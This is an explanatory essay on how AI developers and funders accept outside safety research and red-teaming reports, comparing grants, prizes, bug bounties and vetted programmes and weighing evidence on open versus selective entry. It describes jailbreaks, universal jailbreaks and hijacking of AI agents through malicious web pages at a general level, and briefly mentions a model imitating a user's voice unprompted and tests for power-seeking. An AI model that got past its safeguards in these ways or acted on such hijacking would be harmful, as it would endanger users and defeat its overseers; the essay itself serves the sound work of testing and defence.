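# Who may submit AI safety research proposals and red-teaming findings, and on what terms

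## Grants, prizes and bug bounties: how outside work is submitted

AI safety research is the effort to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their makers did not intend. Companies that build these systems, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, do much of this research themselves. They also accept work from outsiders, as do the charities and public bodies that fund the field. Some outsiders propose research they would like to do, while others report flaws they have already found in a system, often for money.

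Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. For example, someone might, with a bank's permission, try to get the bank's chatbot to reveal another customer's balance. The bank has to decide whether to let outsiders do this, which discoveries it will pay for, and whether the testers may talk about them afterwards. AI developers face the same choices, with the added difficulty that a report useful for repairing a safeguard may also help someone else get past it.

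### What the money buys

A grant pays for work that nobody has done yet, so the funder has to judge a plan and the person behind it. According to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), the company reviewed over a thousand applications in the first two years of its Cybersecurity Grant Program and funded 28 projects, on subjects such as secure code generation and automated defence against attacks. That is fewer than three for every hundred applications. (The programme funds security research, which overlaps with AI safety but is not the same field.)

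Prizes go to the best finished entries in a contest. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company that tests models for the large AI developers, runs a public website, the Arena, where people compete to get AI models to break their own rules. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company's October 2026 competition offered $300,000 and was sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The organiser of such a contest knows the cost in advance, however many people enter.

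A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid report of a flaw. It need not have a closing date or a ranking, but being first usually matters. If several people report the same flaw to Anthropic's security bounty, Anthropic pays only the first, provided its staff can reproduce the flaw from the report.

Under a red-teaming contract, the client pays for the tester's time, even if the tester finds no flaws. Companies often sign such contracts with specialist firms. Abdullahi's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* describes one ongoing arrangement, in which the security firm SpecterOps simulates attacks on OpenAI's corporate and cloud systems.

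These differences determine who bears the risk of unsuccessful work. A grantee whose experiment fails is still paid for the year, while a bounty hunter or contest entrant works first and may earn nothing. That presumably suits people who have another income or enjoy the work enough to do it anyway. Gray Swan also invites its best contestants to join real testing engagements, so they can qualify through their contest results rather than a CV. Kahn reports that the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

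### One submission, five decisions

The organiser of any grant, prize or bug bounty has to decide who may enter, whom to admit, what is in scope, how to judge submissions, and what to pay, keep secret or publish. Suppose a microbiology student finds a wording that gets a chatbot to answer a question about a dangerous pathogen that it would normally refuse. Her wording is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. If it works across many different questions, it is a universal jailbreak. Developers worry far more about these because a single one can get a model to answer questions across a whole subject.

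An eligibility rule is a published condition on who may take part, such as age, country or employer. In bug bounties these rules can be light. Anthropic's security bounty excludes people on sanctions lists and residents of countries under United States sanctions, but it does not require a degree or institutional affiliation. The solver pool, meaning the people who actually take part, is always smaller than the population the rules allow, and it can shrink for reasons other than the rules. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to test frontier models, because attacking an AI agent (a system that browses the web or takes other actions for its user) requires more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did.

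**Who is admitted.** Vetting is the organiser's check on an individual's identity, experience or trustworthiness. Public bounties mostly skip it, since a researcher can sign up on the platform and file a report, but developers do vet people who test for biological risks. When OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for biological jailbreaks into a permanent private programme in July, it asked applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and allowed only those it selected to do the testing. Anyone with a ChatGPT account may apply, so the student is eligible, but OpenAI decides whether to admit her.

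A programme's scope is the systems and kinds of finding it accepts. The public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March accepts reports that an attacker can reliably hijack a user's AI agent and extract private information. It doesn't accept reports that the chatbot used rude language. It also excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI refers people interested in those to its private campaigns.

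So a programme can be open at one step and closed at another. Anyone can submit to OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, but this student's finding is out of scope. OpenAI's biology bounty was set up to collect what she has found, but it accepts submissions only from people OpenAI has approved. Anyone can attack the models on Gray Swan's public Arena, all of which have their safeguards switched on. The company sometimes tests models without safeguards in private arenas with vetted participants.

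**How the organiser judges it.** Suppose the student applies to Anthropic's invited programme for universal jailbreaks and gets in. Her report then goes to triage, a first review to decide which reports are valid, new and serious. At OpenAI, for example, a reviewer might repeat a reported agent hijacking ten times and see it succeed three times. The reviewer would then close the report, because OpenAI requires such attacks to work at least half the time. Anthropic's test for jailbreaks is less mechanical. It gives accepted participants a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) says that staff grade the answers a jailbreak extracts for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric, and set the payment on a sliding scale at the company's sole discretion. An outsider therefore can't work out beforehand what a partial success would earn.

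In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Reviewers add up scores on four axes: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. If the first score is zero, reviewers stop there. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could discover it then. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. Under this scale, the value of a finding depends partly on what other tools can do at the time, which the tester can't control.

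Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. In return, participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to publish or share what they learn. They may tell colleagues that they belong to the programme, but they may not describe their jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed the problem. Anthropic may indefinitely keep, share and publish the data they submit. Its security bounty for ordinary software flaws has looser terms. The company supports researchers' right to publish and asks to coordinate the timing. Researchers whose careers depend on publications might reasonably care more about the right to publish than about the money.

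### From software flaws to model behaviour

Software companies paid for bug reports long before chatbots existed. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* gives the usual reasoning, which is that a company hears about bugs it would otherwise have missed, and hackers have a reason to report a flaw instead of exploiting it.

On 11 April 2023, OpenAI launched a bug bounty program that invited security researchers, "ethical hackers, and technology enthusiasts" to report flaws through Bugcrowd, a platform that handles submissions and payments for many companies (OpenAI, 2023). The program offered between $200 and $20,000 per finding. *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* (Pringle, 2023) reported more than 500 sign-ups and 14 accepted vulnerabilities within about a day. Most rewards were between $200 and $300, but one award of $6,500 raised the average to $1,287.50.

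OpenAI excluded the model's own behaviour from this bounty and asked people to report model safety issues on a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that these issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This explanation has some merit. An engineer can fix a flaw that exposes payment details and then check that the fix works. If a model can be talked into giving dangerous advice, there may be no single line of code to repair, and another person may get the same advice with different words.

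Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, published in August 2024, offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks against a safety system the company had not yet released. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a defined number of specific harmful questions. This partly addressed the difficulty of paying for vague complaints about behaviour, because it gave the company something close to a pass-or-fail test. Such programmes were rare at the time. Anthropic already ran an invited bounty for safety issues in its released models, so Axios slightly overstated the case when it wrote that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs.

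The 2024 programme was by invitation only because, Anthropic said, a small group would let it refine its processes and answer submissions promptly. It planned to widen access later. Anthropic gave much the same reason for a second invited round in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), and in March 2026 its standing programme for biological jailbreaks still required an application and an invitation. Access is somewhat more open for hacking jailbreaks. Alongside the draft severity scale, Anthropic started a programme on HackerOne, another bounty platform, where security researchers can submit hacking jailbreaks in its model Claude Fable 5, though it announced no reward for them.

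In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Google paid for certain kinds of attack on its models but excluded jailbreaks, Meta restricted its bounties to privacy and security, and the institute listed nothing for DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. OpenAI had let safety researchers apply for early access to new models but had not announced any payment.

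OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty followed on 25 March 2026. By then OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The new programme covered misuse and safety problems that are not ordinary security flaws, but it kept some of the reasoning of 2023. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that a submitted problem must be capable of causing material harm and must have a clear set of steps that would fix it, because OpenAI wants to reward bug fixes, not suggestions for general improvement. Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, put the maximum reward at $7,500, compared with $100,000 for the security bounty.

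Researchers submitted jailbreaks through private programmes, which paid more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 in April to the first person whose single prompt could get the model to answer all five of the programme's biological test questions. A reward for the first complete success is closer to a prize than to an ordinary bounty. In July OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. The company's maximum security bounty was already higher and has since risen further. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported in November that the base maximum for exceptional findings was still $100,000, but that new bonuses could raise the total to $172,000.

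### Where people disagree

People who run, use or criticise these channels hold roughly five views about how open they should be, some of them compatible. The first is that anyone should be able to enter, since nobody knows in advance who will spot a given flaw. The second is that organisers should admit only vetted testers, at least where a successful finding would be dangerous if misused. The third, held by many grant funders, is that careful selection among applicants can identify who will do the work well, even though funders have to choose before there is any work to look at. The fourth is that developers should offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend the account of someone who tests a system in good faith, invited or not. This would matter to people like the student if Anthropic turns her down and she keeps testing anyway. The fifth is that organisers should choose testers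 from the groups a system affects, because those people may recognise harms that security experts would not think to look for.

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as who deserves a say in how AI systems behave. But much of it is about questions that evidence could answer, including whether open contests find flaws that invited groups miss, whether reviewers can handle the number of reports that open submission brings in, and whether larger rewards or stricter secrecy change who takes part.

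## The case for letting anyone enter

People who favour open entry think that an organiser should judge the work and ignore who sent it in. A degree, an employer or a list of publications only helps the organiser guess whether someone will find a flaw, and the organiser's staff don't need to guess if they can test the flaw themselves. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) illustrates this with a prize from 1714, when the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find a ship's longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser to the board that judged the entries, was sure that only astronomy could provide one. The practical solution was a clock built by John Harrison, an unknown Yorkshire carpenter and clockmaker whom the board would have had no obvious reason to invite.

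One story can't show that open entry works in general, since we remember Harrison because he won. The general argument is statistical.

### The best of many

Suppose an organiser could measure the quality of every entry, and that quality followed a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that roughly describes adult heights. Most entries would be near the average, with a few far above it. Distance from the average is usually measured in standard deviations. About one entry in six would be more than one standard deviation above the average, and only about one in 740 would be more than three above.

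With ten entries, the organiser can expect the best one to be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. With 100 entries the figure is about 2.5, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2. More entries do not raise the average, but the organiser of a prize may need only one very good entry.

If a company invites ten testers who are, on average, one standard deviation better than the people who would enter an open contest, their best entry should be about 2.5 standard deviations above the open contest's average. That is about as good as the best of 100 open entries and well short of the best of 1,000. To match 1,000 open entries, the ten would need an average advantage of 1.7 standard deviations, which would make a typical invited tester better than about 95% of the open pool. The gains shrink as the pool grows, however. Going from 10 entries to 100 adds almost a full standard deviation to the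 best entry, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only about 0.7 and gives the organiser 900 more entries to read.

A company that runs a bug bounty wants to hear about every serious flaw, so the best single report matters less. Having more testers still helps, because it makes each flaw more likely to be found. If one tester in 200 would notice a particular flaw, a group of ten has about a 5% chance of finding it, and a group of 1,000 has a more than 99% chance.

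These figures depend on assumptions that real contests often break, one of which is that entries are independent of each other. Suppose half of the variation in quality comes from something all the entrants share, such as a forum post they have all copied. The expected best of 1,000 entries then falls from 3.2 to about 2.3, which is lower than the expected best of 100 independent entries.

The comparison between the open pool and the invited group also assumes that quality varies equally within each. A company might invite ten people with very different backgrounds, and so get a group whose quality varies 50% more. If these ten also have the average advantage of one standard deviation, their expected best is about 3.3, slightly ahead of 1,000 open entrants, so a small group chosen for variety as well as skill can match a much larger open pool.

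The organiser also has to recognise the best entry. If the judges' errors vary as much as true quality does, the entry they rank first out of 1,000 will have an expected quality of about 2.3 instead of 3.2. If they picked a winner at random, they would get an average entry however many people took part. Some AI safety findings are much easier to judge than others. It is fairly easy to check whether an agent has sent a user's bank details to a stranger, but much harder to say how far a partial answer about a pathogen would help someone trying to make a weapon.

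### Outsiders at InnoCentive

InnoCentive was a website where companies posted research problems, most of which their own scientists had tried and failed to solve. Anyone with internet access could register, and the companies judged solutions without knowing who had submitted them. Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 of these problems, from 26 companies in ten countries, with an average prize of just under $30,000. The companies declared 49 of them solved, or about 30%, which is impressive given that some companies had already spent several years on their problems.

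The solver pool was much smaller than the crowd that InnoCentive could reach. The site had up to 80,000 registered scientists, but on average only about 240 opened the full description of a problem and about ten submitted a solution. So the right number to put into the calculation above is usually closer to ten than to 80,000. InnoCentive's advantage probably came less from the sheer number of attempts than from the way people selected themselves. Scientists could look through the problems and put in the work only where they thought they knew something useful. (Solved problems received 17 submissions on average and unsolved ones received seven, but that may just mean that easier problems attract more people.)

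Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed everyone who had submitted a solution and got 320 complete replies. They asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 7, how far the problem lay outside their own field. Each additional point raised the odds of winning by about 3.3%. By that estimate, people for whom the problem was completely outside their field had odds about a fifth higher than people for whom it was completely within it. Jeppesen and Lakhani think this is because outsiders bring methods that specialists would not consider. They mention a chemical engineering problem that had long held up one company until an outside physicist solved it using electromagnetism.

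The typical successful outsider seems to have been a hard-working specialist from a different field rather than an amateur. Of the solvers who replied, 65% had doctorates and 19% had other advanced degrees. Winners reported spending about 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 for everyone else, and nearly three quarters of winners built at least partly on earlier solutions, their own or other people's. People who listed fewer scientific interests were, if anything, slightly more likely to win.

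The evidence for the outsider effect is also fairly weak. The effect was only just statistically significant in the main analysis, and it was no longer significant when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams. The choice of problems also matters, because a company's chemists had usually tried the obvious chemistry before it posted a chemistry problem, which gave a physicist a better chance of solving it. An AI developer is in a similar position if its staff have already spent months attacking a model, but the result is less relevant to a model that nobody has tested.

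Jeppesen and Lakhani, who describe women as outsiders to the scientific establishment, also estimated that being a woman raised the probability of winning by 23.4%. However, only seven women in the survey had won. Among everyone who submitted a solution, 9 of 113 women won (8.0%), compared with 50 of 880 men (5.7%). The difference is in the same direction, but nine winners are too few to establish it. Still, blind judging let some people win whom a company might never have approached.

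### Effort falls as rivals arrive

The best-of-many calculation assumes that contestants work equally hard whatever their odds of winning. Economists who study contests have long doubted this, because as more people enter, each has a smaller chance of winning and less reason to try. In some theoretical models, the ideal number of contestants is two.

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested this with data from TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions. TopCoder divided the entrants to each competition into online "rooms" of up to 20 people, gave every room the same three problems, and scored the solutions automatically. Room sizes varied for reasons that had little to do with the problems, such as contestants signing up and then not appearing, so the researchers could compare larger and smaller rooms working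 on the same problem, after allowing for differences in skill. They had 9,661 observations covering 645 problems.

Each additional contestant lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, from a typical average of 283, but hardly changed the top score. It seems that people tried less hard, or at least performed worse, and that each extra person made up for this by adding another chance at an excellent solution.

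The overall effect depended on the problem. About half of the problems belonged to a single branch of programming and had a standard method of solution. In one of these, contestants had to work out how many overlapping playing cards it would take to extend a given distance over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. Other problems combined several branches. One required geometry, graph theory and other mathematics to calculate a basketball player's chances of scoring or passing, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it produced a working solution. Each extra contestant lowered the winning score by about 5.5 points on the standard problems but raised it by about 2.2 on the mixed ones. Boudreau and his colleagues concluded that organisers should encourage free entry only when it is highly uncertain how to solve a problem.

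Getting past a model's safeguards looks more like the basketball problem than the playing cards problem, because no standard method works on every new model and it is hard to predict who will succeed. The TopCoder results therefore give some support to open red-teaming contests. But almost all of the rooms had 15 to 20 people, so we can't safely extrapolate to a contest with thousands. TopCoder's tasks also took 75 minutes at most, while a serious attempt on a well-defended model may take days.

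*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an influential earlier model in which every contestant makes less effort as more people enter. In the corrected version, some highly skilled contestants may work harder, because with more rivals they need a better entry to win. If that holds in practice, open entry may discourage the strongest contestants less than the older models implied.

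TopCoder's rooms also suggest a practical compromise. The company kept them small partly so that a field of several hundred wouldn't intimidate people, and each room had its own ranking and, when there was money, its own prizes. An organiser who copied this could accept a thousand red-teamers while each competed directly with only 19 others, but would have to divide the prize money among 50 rooms.

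A bug bounty can discourage people even more than a contest, because the second person to report a flaw usually gets nothing. In May 2026, Anthropic warned participants in its security bounty that it was already working on a general fix for a group of flaws in Claude Code, its programming tool. It still welcomed reports of these flaws but said it would probably close them as duplicates. A tester who read that notice would sensibly look elsewhere, which is useful because the company already knows about those problems. The effect is less useful when testers avoid a product just because they assume someone else has already reported its flaws.

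### Does diversity beat ability?

Jeppesen and Lakhani explain their results partly through the work of Lu Hong and Scott Page, who argued that a varied team can outperform a team of the best individuals. This work is a poor mathematical proof of the case for open entry, though supporters may be tempted to treat it as one.

Hong and Page's 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, begins with a computer simulation. The simulation has 2,000 positions arranged in a ring, each with a random height. A "problem solver" is a list of three step lengths between 1 and 20, such as 4, 12 and 13. It starts somewhere on the ring, tries each step in turn, moves whenever the new position is higher, and stops when none of its steps leads upwards. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. In this setup, ten solvers chosen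 at random from the 6,840 possible lists did better as a team than the ten that performed best individually.

They argued that the best solvers tend to be alike, so when one gets stuck, the others often get stuck in the same place. They also presented a theorem that was supposed to explain the result. Page later wrote that the claim that diversity trumps ability was as true as 1 + 1 = 2.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem contains an error and that, once corrected, it has almost no content. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the highest point alone, that all the solvers together always find it, and that identical copies of one solver achieve no more than a single copy. Thompson illustrates the result with six solvers, one for each face of a die. A team chosen by rolling the die 50 times will almost certainly include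 all six solvers, so it will succeed. If the die is instead rolled 10,000 times and the best 50 solvers are chosen from the results, they will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, which sometimes fails. The mixed team wins only because the other team consists of identical copies. Employers choosing among real applicants and companies choosing testers never face that choice.

Thompson reproduced the simulation but disputed what it showed. She built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than a typical random team. She concluded that the simulation illustrates the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about.

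I don't think that last test settles the matter, because the measure of diversity is a bad one.

Hong and Page's diversity measure compares two lists position by position, so it counts 10, 6, 17 and 17, 10, 6 as completely different, even though both repeat the same three steps in the same cycle. Both lists were among the ten best solvers in Thompson's rerun. A team could therefore score highly for diversity while its members searched in nearly the same way. This point supports the general idea of diversity more than it supports Hong and Page, who chose the measure. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and reached a similar middle position. They think diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

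Even a sound version of the theorem would have limited relevance to contests and bounties. Page's *Making the Difference* attributes the gains in problem solving to people combining their methods, and explicitly not to a portfolio of separate attempts. Contestants and bounty hunters mostly make separate attempts, and they have good reason to hide their methods from each other. Hong and Page's work is therefore better suited to arguing for mixed teams, including invited ones. The case for open entry has to rest on the best-of-many calculation and the evidence from real contests.

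### What "open" programmes accept

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty comes close to judging only the work. OpenAI announced it without any condition on age, nationality, profession or employer, and researchers submit reports through Bugcrowd. OpenAI does restrict what they may submit. It accepts reports of agents being hijacked, agents carrying out forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways to evade a suspension or get past controls on automated accounts.

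OpenAI's rule for this category, that a hijacking must work at least half the time, makes reports easier to check but excludes some attacks that could do real damage. For example, if a malicious web page can hijack one visiting agent in ten, it will hijack about 100 of the first 1,000 that visit, yet a report of this attack would not qualify.

Anthropic's public security bounty covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful answers and false statements by the model are out of scope, although Anthropic provides an email address for reporting them. The bounty also excludes denial-of-service attacks, physical break-ins, and attempts to trick employees. There are good reasons not to invite the public to do these things, but the exclusions mean that someone skilled at getting people to reveal their passwords can't use that skill here, even if the findings might be valuable.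 Participants must include a working demonstration of the flaw, and Anthropic may reject AI-written reports that are false or merely theoretical.

Gray Swan's Arena is open in a different way, because its contestants are there to produce jailbreaks and agent hijackings. For the October 2026 competition it released new scenarios each week, and it now offers beginners' challenges between competitions. Fredrikson told Kahn that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could probably become fairly competent without years of experience. The Arena's rules require a human participant to drive each AI agent being tested. If a participant ignores a misbehaving agent, Gray Swan bars them from the current competition and future ones. So the company judges participants to some extent, but only by how they behave after they enter.

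### Who is still shut out

Sanctions create the clearest exclusion. Anthropic's bar on sanctioned countries depends on residence, so an Iranian researcher in Toronto may take part if she is not on a sanctions list herself, while a colleague of any nationality living in Tehran may not. The wording doesn't distinguish between a full embargo and sanctions on particular officials or industries, so a researcher in a country under partial sanctions might not know whether she is eligible. These rules exclude people regardless of the quality of their work. By the best-of-many argument, that is a loss, but a company can't waive sanctions law.

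Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's policy sets a minimum age or a condition about tax. A 15-year-old might still be unable to collect a reward, because the platform that handles the reports may have its own terms, and a company may need tax details before it can pay. Anthropic requires testers to create accounts with an email address issued by HackerOne, so in practice they need to join that platform first.

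An employer can be an obstacle even when the organiser has no rule about employers. People who report a flaw to Anthropic must confirm that they are the rightful authors of the work and give the company full rights to use the report. A security engineer whose employment contract assigns her discoveries to her employer may not be free to do this, even if she found the flaw at the weekend. Before a winner could transfer a solution to the company that had posted the problem, InnoCentive contacted the winner's employer to make sure that it gave up any claim. A scientist whose employer refused could presumably enter and produce the best solution, but not sell it.

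For an AI safety researcher, scope probably matters more than any of these personal conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic pay the general public mainly for flaws that their staff can reproduce and fix. Their paid programmes for universal jailbreaks are open only to people they have approved. If the only aim were to find as many weaknesses as possible, the TopCoder results would be a reason to open those programmes to everyone, since nobody knows in advance which approach to a jailbreak will work. But this calculation includes only the benefit of a better finding, not the harm the finder could do by using it or passing it on.

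## The case for admitting only vetted testers

Someone who gets past a chatbot's biology safeguards has a working jailbreak and the answers it produced, either of which might help someone make a weapon. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) count this among the risks of red teaming, warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak can speed up its misuse, and recommend strict controls on access and on how testers disclose what they find. An organiser who takes reports from anybody can't enforce many of these controls. A stranger using a false name could collect the reward and also sell the same jailbreak.

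### Access, expertise and staff time

Developers also want outsiders to test models that the public can't use yet. Ahmad and colleagues describe a range of versions a company may give testers, from an early model without safeguards to the released product. The early model gives staff some idea of what a person could do after bypassing every safeguard, though it may be harder to use and less helpful than the final version. The released product shows how the whole system performs, but attackers get access to it at the same time as testers.

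Anthropic (2025) gave its invited testers early access to new classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. If the test had been open to everyone, attackers could have spent weeks practising on a safeguard that Anthropic was still improving.

Expertise is another reason to be selective. A model might produce a convincing laboratory procedure that leaves out an essential step. A virologist might notice the omission at once, but most people couldn't. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because testers need to know more to judge the answers of more capable models. OpenAI had scientists assess how well its o1 models could plan biological experiments, which a member of the public probably couldn't have done.

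This reason is weaker for a jailbreak bounty, because the tester only has to extract the answers and the company's own staff judge how dangerous they are. The lawyer who ranked first on Gray Swan's original Arena might be excellent at getting a virology protocol out of a model that is supposed to withhold it, even though he would be a poor choice to assess the protocol.

Anthropic's wish to answer submissions promptly is a good argument for a small group, but it doesn't show who should be in it. Anthropic could admit 50 applicants by lottery and answer them just as quickly. To justify choosing the 50 most experienced applicants, it also needs to believe that they will find more problems per hour of staff time, which is plausible.

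Knowing who the testers are can also help a developer check its monitoring. Anthropic runs its current programme partly to find out whether its monitoring systems detect jailbreaks. Staff can presumably compare a known tester's reports with what the monitoring caught, which they can't do with an anonymous attacker who never reports anything.

### The two invited bounties

The public terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for biological jailbreaks differ in several ways.

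| | OpenAI: Bio Bounty Program | Anthropic: Model Safety Bug Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Short form asking for name, affiliation and experience, open continuously | Application form, open continuously, followed by an invitation through HackerOne |
| Account needed | An existing ChatGPT account | A HackerOne account, then a Claude developer account under a HackerOne email address |
| Current target | GPT‑5.6 | The classifiers on Anthropic's most advanced model, with free access for testing |
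| Full reward | $50,000 | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak |
| Partial success | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | Sliding scale, at Anthropic's discretion |
| Secrecy | Non-disclosure agreement | Non-disclosure agreement, though testers may say that they take part |
| Use of submitted data | No term in the announcement | Anthropic may keep, use, share and publish it indefinitely |

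OpenAI's headline reward is larger, but a tester might still prefer Anthropic's terms. Anthropic offers a reward for each new universal jailbreak, so two testers with different methods could both earn one. OpenAI's April reward was only for the first person to succeed, and its July announcement didn't make clear whether a second successful tester would also get $50,000.

OpenAI's test has also become shorter. When the bounty began in July 2025, a single prompt had to get the model to answer ten questions (OpenAI, 2025), but by April 2026 there were only five. If a jailbreak had an independent 80% chance of working on each question, it would work on all five about 33% of the time, but on all ten only about 11% of the time. A five-question test is therefore easier to pass with an unreliable method, unless OpenAI also made the questions harder.

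Under OpenAI's April terms, its non-disclosure agreement covered prompts, answers, findings and all communications. Anthropic also forbids participants to reveal the test questions, details of its safeguards or other participants' names. A tester who thinks Anthropic underpaid her can't publish her jailbreak to show its value.

The published terms give much less detail about how to get in. Neither company says how much experience is enough, whether an independent researcher has a realistic chance, how many people it has admitted, or whether it explains rejections. In 2025, Anthropic said it wanted experienced red teamers or people who had shown they could find jailbreaks, but its current terms don't include this.

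For OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), applicants had to send their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. The microbiology student could have made up for her lack of experience with a clever plan. OpenAI dropped the plan from its July 2026 form, which makes the form quicker to complete but pushes OpenAI towards judging people by their credentials, the practice that supporters of open entry object to.

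People from earlier rounds also have an advantage. In April, OpenAI invited people from an existing list of trusted biology red-teamers alongside new applicants, and Anthropic began its 2025 round with participants from the year before. This is understandable, since staff already know how these people work, but a group drawn repeatedly from the same people may keep trying similar approaches. In the best-of-many calculation, extra testers add much less when their results depend on something they all share.

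### Recruiting experts before a release

A company can be selective and still choose different kinds of testers each time. OpenAI has used outside testers before major releases since DALL‑E 2, an image generator it launched in 2022. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's staff usually choose the first topics to test, because they have seen the early results and know which new abilities to expect. They ask what could go wrong, who might cause it and who would be harmed, and then look for testers with relevant knowledge.

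For GPT‑4, OpenAI chose experts in the natural sciences and cybersecurity, and people who could test whether the model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL‑E 3, it was more concerned about misleading images and biased portrayals of people. After choosing testers, staff decide which version of the system to provide and how much freedom to allow. Someone looking for unfamiliar risks may get very open instructions, while someone testing a known risk may get a specific scenario and a form to fill in. Testers usually record the prompt, the response, the type of problem and how serious they think it is. During testing, they can also suggest subjects that the staff missed.

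OpenAI (2023) tried to make this recruitment more systematic by setting up a Red Teaming Network, a standing group of experts it could call on at different stages of a model's development. It sought people from around the world in fields including chemistry, law, child safety, anthropology and linguistics. Applicants had to have expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest, but they did not need technical skills or experience with AI. OpenAI favoured people who spoke more than one language. It paid members for their work on projects, which could take as little as five hours a year, and usually required them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Applications closed on 1 December 2023.

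The network selected its members, but its criteria were broader than those of the biology bounties. Members also had no reason to hide their methods from each other to win a prize, and OpenAI planned to let them discuss red teaming between projects. As designed, the network is close to the small, varied group that could match 1,000 open entrants in the best-of-many calculation, but how close it came in practice depends on whom OpenAI called on.

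Expert testing has produced useful findings. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of GPT‑4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI then built safeguards against this and tests to check that they worked. With DALL‑E 3, staff took prompts written by red teamers, used GPT‑4 to generate many more like them, and automatically checked whether the system refused or rewrote the ones that broke its rules. This method lets a few experts' work cover many more prompts, although the generated prompts are likely to resemble problems people have already noticed.

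A company can also meet its responsibilities to testers more easily when it knows who they are. Red teamers may spend hours producing violent or hateful material. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent, which would be hard to provide for thousands of strangers.

Early access creates a fairness problem, however. Testers who also do research or run businesses may gain an advantage by seeing a model before their competitors do, which Ahmad and colleagues call "picking early winners". A start-up founder who gets a model a month early could have a product ready on launch day. OpenAI's rule against conflicts of interest should have helped, but the people who know most about a subject often have a professional interest in it.

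### Verified access in 2026

In 2026 the companies applied the same idea to people who want to use powerful models for their own work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only approved users in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences can use Mythos. This restriction directly affects outside testers, because many of them use AI models to look for flaws in other software.

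Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three levels of access since October:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply, including bug bounty hunters. They have to describe their work and show a government photo ID, and may have to take a selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
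- Red Team Access covers authorised attempts to break into computer systems. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each, and Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks.
- Specialized Access is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks. Each can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews the applications with the United States government.

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, grew out of a scheme that began in February with automated identity checks for individuals. It now has a Blue level for defensive work and a Red level for authorised attacks. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, prove their identity, have a paid account and secure it with a physical security key. OpenAI says that buying a subscription or signing a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Even for approved Blue users, several models, including GPT‑6.2 Astra,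 refuse as many requests as they do for everyone else.

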